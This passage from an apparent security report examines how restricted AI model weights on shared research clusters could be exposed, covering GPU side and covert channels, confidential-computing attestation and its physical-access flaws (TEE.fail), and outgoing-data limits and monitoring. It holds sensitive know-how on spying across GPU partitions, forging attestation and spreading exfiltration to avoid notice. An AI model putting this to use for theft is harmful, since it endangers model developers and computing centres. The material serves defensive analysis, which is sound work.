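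In a covert channel, two programs use the same effect deliberately to communicate. One creates load in an agreed pattern, and the other measures it. They can send any data that the sending program can already read. A side-channel attacker needs no cooperating program but learns only what the victim's activity happens to give away.

### Two users on one GPU

*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested three NVIDIA gaming cards, the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090, on which two users' programs took turns. While one user trained an image-recognition model, a spy program with no special rights worked out which of 20 well-known models it was, with an average F1 score of 94 per cent. (An F1 score counts both wrong and missed identifications. Here it is close to the share of correct answers, and guessing would score about 5 per cent.) The result hardly changed when the victim trained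 on pictures that the researchers had not used to prepare the spy. About 92 per cent of the time, the same method could also tell which of 200 websites the other user was opening. The method did slightly better when MPS let the two programs run at once.

Separate virtual machines did not prevent this kind of spying either. Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, divided an NVIDIA A10 between virtual machines, as several cloud companies do. From one machine, they identified with 91 per cent average accuracy which of 100 websites a user of another was visiting. They recognised 44 of the sites every time and two less than half the time. They also located opponents hidden behind walls in the video game Counter-Strike 2. Websites and games matter little on a research cluster, but these users were much better isolated from each other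 than two jobs on an ordinary node are.

An attacker doesn't always need to use the GPU, because NVIDIA's monitoring functions let any user on the computer see how busy the card's video and image decoders are. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the load on an RTX 3080's video decoder to tell 40 websites apart with 89 per cent accuracy. On an A100, the load on the image decoder differed between four image-recognition models during training, because a larger model takes longer over each batch of pictures and requests new ones less often. This gives an attacker a hint about which model is running.

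### Across hardware partitions

MIG's separate partitions should be harder to spy through, and they were on the A100. Gu and colleagues could send messages between two partitions of that card, but ordinary programs leaked too little information for them to identify anything.

Attacks on the newer H100 were more successful. A spy in one partition identified which of 20 language models was running in another, again with an F1 score of 94 per cent. It could also estimate the length of the model's answers. For GPT-Neo, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, it found the exact length 97 per cent of the time for answers of 30 to 100 tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word). The length of the question was harder to find, and almost impossible for one Llama model. Results on the H200 were consistent with these, and changing the driver made no difference.

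The most recent study, *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026), examined the GH200, the chip in both Isambard-AI and Alps, which tightly couples a GPU with a CPU. It found that the chip's partitions share the driver and a set of counters that help determine which data moves into the GPU's memory. A spy in one partition could again identify which of 20 language models was running in another, with up to 94 per cent accuracy. The spy could also estimate the combined length of a question and answer to within about five tokens on average, though the study tested this on only 20 prompts and one small model. Programs that did not use the GPU were also exposed, and the spy could identify which of 25 standard CPU benchmarks was running with up to 89 per cent accuracy.

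The attack works only when two users share a chip, so a user who has reserved a whole chip is not exposed to it. It therefore does not show that users of Isambard-AI or Alps can spy on each other this way.

### From the next GPU

Fast direct links connect the four GPUs on an Isambard-AI node. Even if nobody else uses the two that hold our 140 GB model, the other two may be running somebody else's job.

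*Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta and colleagues, 2023) showed on NVIDIA's DGX servers that a program on one GPU could observe another GPU's cache. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2025) examined the links between GPUs, which NVIDIA calls NVLink, on a DGX-1 with eight P100 GPUs and a rented Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. The spying program and its victim used different GPUs but shared a link.

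The spy had to recognise 18 applications, eight of them molecular simulations and ten of them neural networks in training. When the victim used two GPUs, the best F1 score was 98 per cent on the Google machine and 92 per cent on the DGX-1. With eight GPUs, the scores fell to 85 and 91 per cent respectively. To get these scores, the spy used both timing and NVIDIA's performance counters, which record traffic on the links. With timing alone, it scored between 73 and 97 per cent.

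These results all came from within a single virtual machine or server. There is less evidence that the attacks work between virtual machines. Zhang and colleagues rented a machine with four GPUs from Google, set up two virtual machines on it, and used one to identify which of 50 cartoon characters the other was drawing, with an F1 score of 89 per cent. They did not repeat the test with the 18 applications. They also controlled both virtual machines, so the victim was not another Google customer.

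The single-server finding is more useful for a cluster, because a node has the same arrangement when Slurm gives two users two GPUs each. Giving each user separate GPUs is not enough to prevent a leak. However, the tests covered only the first two generations of NVLink, so the figures may not hold for the links in a GH200 node.

### What a spy would learn about a restricted model

In the experiment that Kim and colleagues call neural network recovery, the spy program picks the name of the running model from a list of 20, without copying the model. The researchers had run all 20 many times beforehand. To prepare the program to recognize an unreleased model, an outsider would need a copy of that model, and someone with a copy would not need the program. The method probably also can't distinguish a harmless model from a version with its refusals removed, because the timings depend mostly on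 a model's architecture, which extra training usually leaves unchanged.

A spy could more plausibly learn that a project is running a model from a known family, when it is running, and how long its answers are. Gu and colleagues suggest that lengths give clues to the task, because a summary has a long input and a short output. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, lengths might also reveal whether the model refused, which is more sensitive, because a refusal is usually much shorter than a full answer. But the exact lengths come from a model that answers one question at a time. Evaluators normally send many questions together to save time, so a spy can see a set of lengths but can't reliably match them to the questions.

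GPU side channels mostly reveal less than other users can already learn from the job queue and command lines on a cluster with default settings. Side channels become a serious concern only after a centre has closed these simpler leaks.

### Has anyone recovered the weights?

Some researchers have recovered parts of a model's design. Kim and colleagues report that Wei and others, working from another virtual machine on the same GPU, used NVIDIA's performance counters to infer settings of three neural networks during training. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) also concerns a network's structure, but on a small chip of the kind used in cameras and robots.

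In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered weights, but their attack needs laboratory equipment close to the chip, and a login on the machine would not be enough. A working chip gives off faint radio waves that vary with the numbers it is processing. The team held a probe over the bare chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer built into other devices, and extracted weights from a two-layer network.

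They then tried a full-size graphics card, an RTX 4090 running a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The antenna was up to a metre away, with a sheet of glass in between. They assumed they already knew seven weights in a group and looked for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked near the top. The result is impressive, but it is very far from copying a model. Horvath and colleagues say that the attack from a distance is not yet practical and that extracting a whole model remains a challenge.

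Stealing even a small number of weights through a side channel matters for safety research, because people often adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights. A thief who has the public model needs only that set. But the thief would have to put equipment beside the right node in a machine room for long enough to record its emissions millions of times. A centre that lets strangers do that is also open to easier kinds of theft. Metal shielding would block attempts from farther away.

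### Why nobody will copy the model this way

A covert channel does not have these limits on what it can carry, so in principle it could transmit every weight. The fastest one in these studies, between two V100s on the Google machine, carried about 70,000 bits a second. At that rate, sending our 140 GB model, which is 1.12 trillion bits, would take about 185 days. The channels between MIG partitions are slower.

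| Sender and receiver | Fastest reported rate | Time to send 140 GB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbouring V100 GPUs (Zhang and colleagues) | 70 kbit/s | 185 days |
| Two partitions of a GH200 (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | 15.5 kbit/s | 2.3 years |
| Two partitions of an A100 (Miao and colleagues) | 6.8 kbit/s | 5 years |
| Two partitions of an H100 (Gu and colleagues) | 1.57 kbit/s | 23 years |
| Two MPS users, through the image or video decoder (Miao and colleagues) | 2 bit/s | 18,000 years |

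A real theft would take longer than these times suggest. On the fastest channel, about one bit in 21 arrived wrong, and correcting the errors would require sending more data. On a cluster like Bath's, where a job could run for a week, the two programs would also have to be placed side by side about 26 times in a row.

Theft of a whole model through a covert channel is implausible, mainly because the sending program needs permission to read the weights. A program with that permission could usually send the whole model over the internet instead, which would take about two minutes at 10 Gbit/s. Even if the centre blocks outgoing connections, the covert channel only carries the data to another user of the same computer, who still has to get it out of the centre.

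But even the slowest MIG channel in the table could carry a small secret quickly. A page of text from an evaluation record is about 24,000 bits and would take 15 seconds. A malicious package that a researcher had installed by mistake could read the page and send it through the channel. This risk is relevant to a centre that has isolated a sensitive project from the network but still lets its jobs share GPUs with jobs from outside the project. Without network isolation, the package would have simpler ways to send the page.

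### From the laboratory to a busy cluster

In all these studies, the researchers placed the spy next to the victim. On a cluster, the scheduler decides who shares with whom, so a spy who wants to watch one particular project may wait a long time to be placed next to it. The spy's odds are better where a centre sets aside only a few GPUs for sharing.

The researchers also prepared their spy programs on the same kind of machine as the victim's, and usually on the same machine. Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained their identification program on a GH200 at CloudLab, a research cloud, then tested it on a GH200 with different software at Lambda, a commercial provider. Accuracy fell from 94 to 72 per cent, which is still far better than guessing. An attacker with an account on the cluster could train the program on the cluster itself.

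Other people's programs also interfere with the spying. Kim and colleagues ran one to three extra programs alongside the spy on the RTX 4090. The average score fell to 74 per cent, and to 50 per cent in the worst case, when the number of extra programs had changed since the spy's preparation. On the H100, two additional programs cut the covert channel's capacity by up to half.

Jin and colleagues expect less interference in practice. Virtual machines with GPUs are expensive, so cloud companies put fewer customers on each card than on an ordinary processor, and customers leave as soon as their work is done. A spy and its victim may therefore be the only users on a card for long periods. This argument seems right for commercial clouds but weaker for universities, where users don't pay by the hour and waiting jobs fill every gap.

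Every result in this section comes from researchers spying on their own programs, so the studies show that the attacks are possible but provide little evidence about whether anybody uses them. Criminals and spies would have reason to prefer other methods, because a stolen key or an unpatched kernel can give them the file itself, while a side channel gives them only its probable name. But a side-channel attack could go unnoticed, since existing detectors look for unusually heavy use of shared hardware, and Kim and colleagues point out that their spy program causes almost none.

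### What NVIDIA says

NVIDIA's replies have shown little concern. It acknowledged receiving Miao and colleagues' findings in 2024. It asked Gu and colleagues to keep theirs secret for three months, then lifted the embargo in October 2025. It decided that the leak between virtual machines was not a bug, but told Jin and colleagues that newer GPUs would separate users better in this respect.

The company wrote to Kim and colleagues that such leaks are hard to remove entirely without a significant loss of speed. It advised people with very sensitive work to use MIG or confidential computing, so that untrusted programs don't share their GPU. The advice about MIG is sound for the attack in question, which depends on users taking turns, but it is less reassuring given the results from the H100 and GH200, where the spy and the victim were in separate MIG partitions.

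NVIDIA argues that the GH200 leak is not a security issue because the information is coarse and customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink, and they seem to be right. NVIDIA is largely right that the information is too coarse to matter, at least for a centre whose main worry is theft of weights. A centre that has promised a developer to keep secret which model it is testing should take the leak more seriously. Neither kind of centre should wait for a driver update, since several of these leaks come from hardware that the partitions share.

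### Which defences to choose first

1. **Don't share.** A project that has a whole node to itself has no neighbour on its GPUs or on the links between them, which removes every software attack described here. A centre with restricted weights already has reason to accept the idle hardware that this can mean, because of leftover data and Rowhammer, so protection from side channels comes at no extra cost.

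2. **Partition the hardware.** Where users have to share a GPU, MIG is much better than taking turns. It stops Kim and colleagues' attack, and on the A100 it also prevented Gu and colleagues from identifying models. On newer chips it leaves the leaks described above, and closing those on the GH200 would mean giving each partition its own counters and separating their use of the driver. If a GPU doesn't support MIG, turns of strictly equal length would hide how much of a turn each program needs.

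3. **Restrict the performance counters.** NVIDIA has let operators reserve these for administrators since 2019, after an earlier attack relied on them. Cloud customers can get around the restriction by installing an older driver in their own virtual machine, as Wei and others did. Users of a cluster normally can't, because the staff install the driver, so the measure works better there. It costs little, although people who need the counters to speed up their programs will have to ask for access. It does not stop a spy that relies on timing. Zhang and colleagues could still identify the cartoon characters within one virtual machine with an F1 score of 83 per cent after giving up the counters. Merely slowing the counters to one reading a second left the spy with 40 per cent, where guessing would have given 2.

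4. **Add noise.** The victim can run a second program that creates random activity, or the operator can make the clocks less precise. Both make the spy's work harder without ending it, as the score of 50 per cent in Kim and colleagues' worst case suggests. Random activity also uses up computing time, and researchers need precise clocks to measure their own programs. This is a last resort for someone who has to share a GPU and has no say in how the centre runs it.

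## Encrypted computation on GPUs

Giving a project whole nodes keeps other users off its GPUs, but administrators and any intruder who gains root access can still copy its model weights. Encrypting the weights on disk helps only until the job starts, because a program has to decrypt them to run the model. On an ordinary node, anyone with root access can then read the decrypted weights or the key.

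RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines confidential computing as a set of technologies that protect data in transit, at rest and in use. An ordinary cluster doesn't protect data in use. Confidential computing hardware encrypts a program's memory or blocks outside access to it, so even the machine's administrators can't read it. A model's owner can also check the machine before sending it the decryption key.

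### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose a developer is willing to lend our 140 GB model to a university but doesn't trust the university's administrators. With an NVIDIA H100, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. **Upload.** The developer encrypts the weights and copies them to the cluster's storage. The key stays on a key server, a computer that the developer controls.
2. **Start.** The job starts a confidential virtual machine on a node. The CPU encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the node's own operating system never has. The GPU restarts in confidential mode, in which it runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA and blocks the node from reading its protected memory.
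3. **Attestation.** The CPU signs a statement of which software the virtual machine started with. The GPU signs a report containing 64 records, which include digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings. Its signing key depends on a secret that NVIDIA burned into the chip at the factory.
4. **Check.** Verification software traces the signatures back to the manufacturers and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the GPU's certificates. It also compares the fingerprints with the values that NVIDIA publishes.
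5. **Release.** If everything matches, the key server sends the key to the virtual machine over an encrypted connection.
6. **Loading.** The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and encrypts them again for transfer to the GPU, which decrypts them on arrival. The model can then run.

NVIDIA has published few details of how its part works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed much of the design by monitoring the traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100. It found that the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, where a hardware barrier protects them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes that memory as encrypted, but it measured only speed and did not test the protection. The first account is more convincing, and it would explain why calculations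 on the GPU hardly slow down.

| Where the weights are | What protects them | What administrators can still see or control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared storage | The owner's encryption | The file's name and size, and when a job reads it |
| The virtual machine's memory | Encryption by the CPU | When the machine runs and how much memory it has |
| Between CPU and GPU | Encryption with keys made for the session | Some details of the commands, and timing that may reveal the size of transfers |
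| GPU memory | A hardware barrier | About 1,000 status fields, most of them undocumented |
| Between GPUs | Encryption on the newer Blackwell GPUs; on Hopper GPUs such as the H100, one tenant gets the whole linked set | The software that sets up the connections |

The arrangement depends heavily on who runs the key server. Anthropic, which has studied confidential computing for its own models, notes that the key server ultimately determines whether an environment is trusted. If the university's administrators ran it, they could approve a machine they had altered. Anthropic is also exploring having other parties check the code and run independent key servers, which might suit a developer and a university that don't trust each other.

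### How much speed it costs

In measurements from 2025 and 2026, the slowdown from confidential mode ranges from almost none to a job taking many times as long. The table compares runs with the mode on and off.

| Study | Hardware and task | Cost of confidential mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, running language models | 4–8% less output |
| Wang and colleagues | One rented H100, running two models | 15–17.5% less output; first word 22–28% later |
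| Yin and Wang | One B300, running models with default settings | 13–27% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200s, running models | 1–3% less output when tuned; 34–39% less on one GPU with default settings |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% more time |
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs, training with emulated encryption | 8.7 times as long on average |

The two H100 studies are *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at ETH Zurich, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from researchers at Anonym, a Mozilla company. The Mozilla paper reports throughput losses of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides the loss by the slower, confidential throughput. The table divides by normal throughput, as the other studies do, so its figures for that paper are lower.

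Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang, who wrote *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), work for Phala, which makes software for confidential computing. Both companies have an interest in reporting small performance losses, but both papers report large ones with default settings and trace them to causes that others can check.

Confidential mode slows communication between the CPU and the GPU but barely affects the GPU's own calculations. Yin and Wang found that a B300 in this mode multiplied large matrices, which is most of the work in a language model, at 99.8 per cent of normal speed. On a B200, each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. One common program for running language models sends about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Sending the commands as a single package removes most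 of this delay.

Copying data slows output further. Programs normally copy one step's results out of the GPU while it starts on the next, but confidential mode makes the copies wait for each other. When Yin and Wang turned off this overlap with one setting, output rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 without confidential mode. Most of the remaining gap came from working without overlap, which also slows output when confidential mode is off.

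Protecting our model on a recent GPU would probably slow it only slightly. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so the 140 GB would fit on one card and there would be no traffic between GPUs to encrypt. Asad and Grunseid tested a compressed model with 72 billion parameters on a single B200 with patched software. Across ten combinations of question and answer length, the median loss of speed was 1.2 per cent and the worst was 6.5 per cent. At those rates, a ten-hour test would take about 7 minutes longer at the median and 42 minutes longer at worst. With the larger loss in the Mozilla study, it would take about two hours longer.

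Loading the model can also be slow. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a model of about 63 GB with the default method, and 8.4 seconds with one designed for confidential mode. At those rates, our model would take ten and a half minutes with the default method or 19 seconds with the other. The longer wait hardly matters before a ten-hour job, but it would be a nuisance for a researcher who switches models every few minutes.

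### Why training results disagree

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest slowdown in the table. When several GPUs train a model together, each calculates its own corrections to the weights, and the GPUs then combine them. With four GPUs, each GPU has to encrypt and decrypt data six times in every round of combining. Large models need many rounds for each training step. GPT-2 XL needed 142, and training took 41.6 times as long as normal. Combining the corrections in larger batches reduced this to about three times.

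These figures are probably far too high for current hardware. NVIDIA had not released the software for confidential training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs. They checked the method against a real H100, but only a single one, so the check did not cover the exchange of corrections between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid later used NVIDIA's own encryption on eight B200s and found an overhead of 10 to 13 per cent. They divided the work between the GPUs differently, so this is not a direct test of Lee and colleagues' figures, but it is much better evidence for a centre buying Blackwell machines now.

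Neither paper measured training across several nodes. In confidential mode, a GPU can't send data directly to the network card, so the data has to be encrypted and passed through the CPU's memory. Lee and colleagues expect this to become the main bottleneck for jobs with more than eight GPUs, so the 10 to 13 per cent figure can't be extrapolated to a job that uses hundreds.

### What encryption leaves exposed

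Confidential computing protects a virtual machine from the node it runs on, but it doesn't protect the weights from programs inside the virtual machine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues point out that anyone who compromises the virtual machine defeats the GPU's protection too. A flaw like Copy Fail in the virtual machine's kernel, or a malicious package that a researcher installs, could therefore expose the model. Attestation doesn't detect a malicious package installed later, because the CPU's statement covers only the software present when the virtual machine starts. A developer who lends restricted weights would have to choose the software in advance and prevent additions, which most researchers would find hard to work with.

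Administrators can still learn something from the traffic. Gu, Valdez and colleagues found that NVIDIA encrypts the content of control commands but leaves most of the accompanying details readable. Someone who controls the node could follow when commands run and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. How long larger transfers take could reveal their size. The team recommended encrypting the remaining details and hiding the timing, and reported its findings to NVIDIA. It couldn't assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed, and this is a significant gap because the weights take that path.

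NVIDIA disables detailed timing and performance measurements in confidential mode, which removes some tools a side-channel attack could use, but its threat model excludes side channels in general. There is also some doubt about combining confidential mode with MIG, since Gu and colleagues, who found the leak between partitions of an H100, could not test the combination before NVIDIA released a driver for it.

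On a B300 server, administrators control the software that sets up the connections between GPUs. Yin and Wang found that a tenant could check the GPUs and the virtual machine but not that software or the routes it had set. A project that uses several GPUs therefore still has to trust the host to connect them correctly. Confidential computing also can't stop administrators from switching the machine off.

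### TEE.fail and the machine room

The most serious published attack requires physical access to the server. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed in October 2025. The researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to observe the traffic between a server's CPU and its memory. They recovered the secret key that Intel processors use for attestation from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, and extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

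With the Intel key, they could sign false statements about any computer. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different machine as their own. Two applications then accepted their computer as protected, although it was running the work unprotected. A key server that made the same mistake would send the attacker the key for the weights.

A software update can't fix this. The CPUs always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Intel's older desktop version varied the encryption with every write, but the company dropped it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic this year. Intel maintains in *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice to customers, that it does not promise protection against such physical attacks, and AMD takes the same position.

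This is less damaging for a research centre than it first appears, because the intruders at Bath, Lengau and Fugaku worked over the network and most of a cluster's administrators rarely need to touch a server. With confidential computing, a model's owner has to trust only the people who can enter the machine room or handle the hardware. The centre still has to control that access, including visits by repair contractors.

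A university can't rely on locking its own machine room, because someone could extract an attestation key from an Intel server anywhere and use it to impersonate a protected machine. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only particular CPUs known to be in secure places. A developer could list the university's processors on the key server and have it refuse all others.

### Why research clusters seldom use it

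The technology suits cloud companies, which already give each customer a virtual machine. NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a virtual machine, whereas Slurm normally starts jobs directly on the node. Alam and colleagues avoided virtual machines on Isambard-AI for speed. Chrapek and colleagues found that an ordinary virtual machine added about 2 to 5 per cent overhead in their CPU tests, even without encryption. That overhead is modest for one sensitive project, but harder to justify for thousands of users who work with public models.

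Many clusters also lack the necessary hardware. NVIDIA introduced confidential mode with the H100, so A100s and the older workstation cards common at universities can't use it. Software to run this mode on a single GPU became available in February 2024, and support for several GPUs followed a year later. The studies above all used servers with Intel or AMD CPUs. The chips in Isambard-AI and Alps combine a GPU with NVIDIA's Arm-based CPU, so a centre with those chips can't assume the same set-up would work.

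Large jobs also depend on direct transfers between nodes over the fast network, and confidential mode blocks these transfers. The shared file system can hold encrypted weights, but somebody has to encrypt them, manage the keys and make sure no job writes an unprotected copy. Chrapek and colleagues note that a confidential virtual machine does not encrypt its disk automatically. A snapshot saved during training could therefore end up readable on the same storage as the encrypted original.

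Few cluster administrators are likely to have experience with running GPUs in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16 per cent performance loss on a task where the true loss was 2 per cent, because an earlier run had left the GPU in a bad state. The usual tools for finding out why a program is slow don't work in confidential mode. A public centre with a team of 35 would have to learn to handle these problems for perhaps one or two projects. Setting aside a few suitable servers would make more sense than converting the whole cluster.

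### Early projects

One project in the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing from public bodies and companies, plans to use confidential computing, mainly to protect patients' data rather than model weights. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with private data, and Indiana University will run small language models in protected hardware to remove identifying details from medical records. OpenMined's *Two Years In* reports that the project had approval to launch in March 2026 but had no results yet. OpenMined's experience with NAIRR also supports the worry about skills, since it found that researchers need training and continuing help, not just a tool listed on a portal.

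The work closest to AI safety has been done in the cloud. In 2024, OpenMined tested confidential computing on H100s with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. They wanted to evaluate a model without showing the developer the questions or the evaluator the weights. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small trial in which the open model GPT-2 stood in for one of Anthropic's and the questions came from a public biology dataset, so the trial put no secret weights or questions at risk.

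OpenMined has since reported the first such evaluation of a proprietary model near the frontier, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and plans to use the findings in voluntary standards. This is encouraging for a university that wants to test a model whose developer won't share readable weights. For now, renting a confidential machine would probably be easier for the university than adding one to its own cluster.

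## Data leaving the cluster, and whether anyone notices

Few research clusters can run a model in encrypted memory, so restricted weights usually sit on shared storage in a form that a successful intruder can read. The intruder still has to send the weights out of the cluster, so the outgoing connection is the last place where a centre can stop the theft. Stopping it there is difficult because research clusters are built to send out very large files quickly.

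### A fast path around the firewall

An office firewall inspects thousands of small connections. Research data travels in a few enormous ones, and a firewall that can't keep up drops some of the packets, the small pieces into which the network divides a file. TCP, the protocol behind most transfers, interprets a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slows down. For older versions of TCP, a standard approximation gives the top speed of one connection:

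speed ≈ packet size ÷ (round-trip time × √loss rate)

If a connection sends packets of 1,460 bytes with a round trip of 80 milliseconds (about what it takes across the Atlantic) and loses one packet in 10,000, it reaches only about 15 Mbit/s, even on a 10 Gbit/s line. At that speed, our 140 GB model would take 21 hours to transfer instead of two minutes. Newer versions of TCP lose less speed, and transfer programs open several connections at once, but a firewall that can't keep up with traffic still wastes a lot of researchers' time.

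Many universities put their data transfer nodes on a separate network at the edge of the campus, with a direct connection out and no ordinary firewall. Engineers at ESnet, which connects the US Department of Energy's laboratories, call this design a Science DMZ. (DMZ stands for "demilitarised zone", a network between an organisation's own machines and the internet.) In place of that firewall, the router accepts connections only to listed services, and the transfer nodes run little except transfer software. A monitoring system can examine a copy of the traffic without slowing the original.

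Monitoring a copy of the network traffic is sensible for open data but weak protection for restricted weights, because it can raise an alarm but does not hold up the transfer while somebody decides whether to allow it. Most transfers are also encrypted, so monitoring shows which machines are communicating, when, and how much they send, but not whether the file is a climate simulation or a language model.

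The size of a transfer isn't enough to identify theft either. A researcher who copies 140 GB of weights to another site on a Friday evening is probably making a backup.

### The alleged theft from Tianjin

On 6 February 2026, an account called FlamingChina posted files on Telegram and said they came from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which serves more than 6,000 clients, including Chinese defence agencies. The account claimed to have over 10 petabytes of data. Yee's CNN article, *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*, reports that the seller was asking thousands of dollars for a preview and hundreds of thousands for everything.

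The published sample is a few gigabytes and includes documents marked "secret" in Chinese, simulations of bombs and missiles, and screenshots of directories and user credentials. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne told CNN that the files were "exactly what I would expect to see from the supercomputing center". Marc Hofer, a security researcher, also judged the sample genuine in netaskari's *China's massive data leak of military secrets ?*, but he did not know whether the seller really had 10 petabytes. He thought someone would eventually have noticed so much data leaving, and he suspected help from inside.

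Hofer later reached a person who claimed to be the hacker. This person said they had entered through a compromised remote-access system and spent about six months copying the data to a large network of machines. In March, they claimed to still have access. netaskari's *NSCC hack* (NSCC here means the Tianjin centre, not Singapore's) describes a screenshot of storage holding roughly the claimed amount. Hofer leaned towards believing the story but said the screenshot was not irrefutable proof.

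CNN could not verify the data's origin or the seller's claims about it, and asked China's science ministry and internet regulator for comment. The Chinese government has not acknowledged a theft, according to BGR's *China Just Allegedly Suffered The Biggest Hack In The Country's History*.

Copying ten petabytes in six months, as claimed, would have needed an average of about 5 Gbit/s, day and night. A large computing centre could easily carry that, since it is half the capacity of a 10 Gbit/s line and a twentieth of a 100 Gbit/s one. The thief would also have needed to store about 55 TB a day, filling some 500 hard disks of 20 TB each by the end.

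So the claim is physically possible, which is weak evidence that it is true. A 5 GB sample takes eight seconds to copy at 5 Gbit/s. It is evidence that somebody got into the centre, or at least obtained files from it, but almost no evidence of what happened in the other six months. The seller also had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

Hofer and Cary disagree about whether anyone would have noticed. Cary thinks the method didn't need great skill, because a defender is less likely to notice small amounts going to many machines than one large flow to one place. That seems enough to explain how the data could have left unnoticed without an insider's help. 55 TB a day spread over 6,000 clients is about 9 GB each, which nobody would question at a supercomputing centre. A centre that compared its total outgoing traffic with earlier months should still have seen a rise, unless its normal traffic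 was far larger.

The disputed total matters little for a centre with restricted weights. Even if the seller exaggerated a thousandfold, the true figure would be 10 TB, the size of 71 copies of our model. A much smaller theft can still be useful to the thief. Fliegerfaust's *Tianjin supercomputer breach*, from an aviation blog, points out that directory structures, software and modelling assumptions may reveal as much about an aircraft programme as a finished document.

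### What a limit on outgoing data would do

A centre can limit how much data leaves the cluster by slowing the connection or setting a daily allowance. The table shows how long it would take a thief to copy out the model weights and an honest researcher to transfer a 5 TB dataset.

| Speed or limit | 140 GB model | 5 TB dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 Gbit/s | Under 2 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 11 hours |
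| 100 Mbit/s | 3 hours | 4.6 days |
| 10 GB a day | 14 days | 16 months |
| 1 GB a day | 140 days | Almost 14 years |

Slowing the connection to 100 Mbit/s would annoy researchers, yet a thief could still copy the weights overnight. Only a daily limit on outgoing data would give staff weeks to notice, but climate and genetics projects could not run under one. 凤凰网, relaying Nikkei Asia, reports that before the November intrusion, Fugaku's operator, RIKEN, had made it easier for outside researchers to exchange data over the network, which also increased the risk of attack. It adds that heavy restrictions could defeat the purpose of sharing the machine.

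Stored weights are unusual in that the people using them rarely need to send much data out of the cluster. Someone testing a model needs its answers, and a 375-word answer takes up about 2 kB, so a limit of 1 GB a day on outgoing data would still let a project export 500,000 answers daily. Incoming data needs no limit, so the team could still download datasets and software at full speed. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights recommends physical limits on bandwidth to defend against the most capable attackers, for much the same reason.

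A daily limit for each user can still let the whole model leave the cluster. If each of 2,000 users can send out 1 GB a day, together they can send 2 TB, or 14 copies of the model. One shared limit should therefore cover everything sent by the storage that holds the weights and the nodes allowed to read it. A separate network device must enforce this limit, because an intruder with root could switch off one set on the node. Staff should also base the limit on the smallest usable copy of the model, since researchers often keep compressed versions.

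Some legitimate work would still suffer. A team that trains its own version of the model and wants to move it to another centre would need somebody to approve an exception. That is tolerable a few times a year, but it would be a serious burden for a group that trains every day and shares each result with partners abroad.

The limit does not protect small secrets. One gigabyte is more than 300,000 pages of text, so a private test set or the record of a successful attack would fit within the first day's allowance. For weights, the limit only delays theft, so somebody has to notice the intruder before the transfer finishes. If an intruder really stayed in Tianjin's systems for six months, they could have taken our model at 1 GB a day with six weeks to spare.

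### What staff can watch

| What staff watch | What might give a thief away | What makes it hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logins | A new country, an odd hour, several accounts from one address | Researchers travel and work at night; a stolen login is otherwise valid |
| Outgoing traffic | A rise in the total, or a destination the project has never used | Large transfers are normal, and encryption hides the contents |
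| File reads | Someone outside the project opening the weights, or a node that has no job for it | Every honest job that runs the model also reads the whole file |
| Job behaviour | Steady full load with no scientific output, as in cryptocurrency mining | Training an AI model also means days of full load; copying a file uses almost none |

Recording all network traffic is impractical, because a single 10 Gbit/s line at full speed carries 108 TB a day, about half the storage limit of an entire Isambard project. Centres can instead keep a short summary of each connection, with the addresses, times and number of bytes. At 100 bytes each, a million summaries take up only 100 MB, and they are enough to calculate daily totals for each project.

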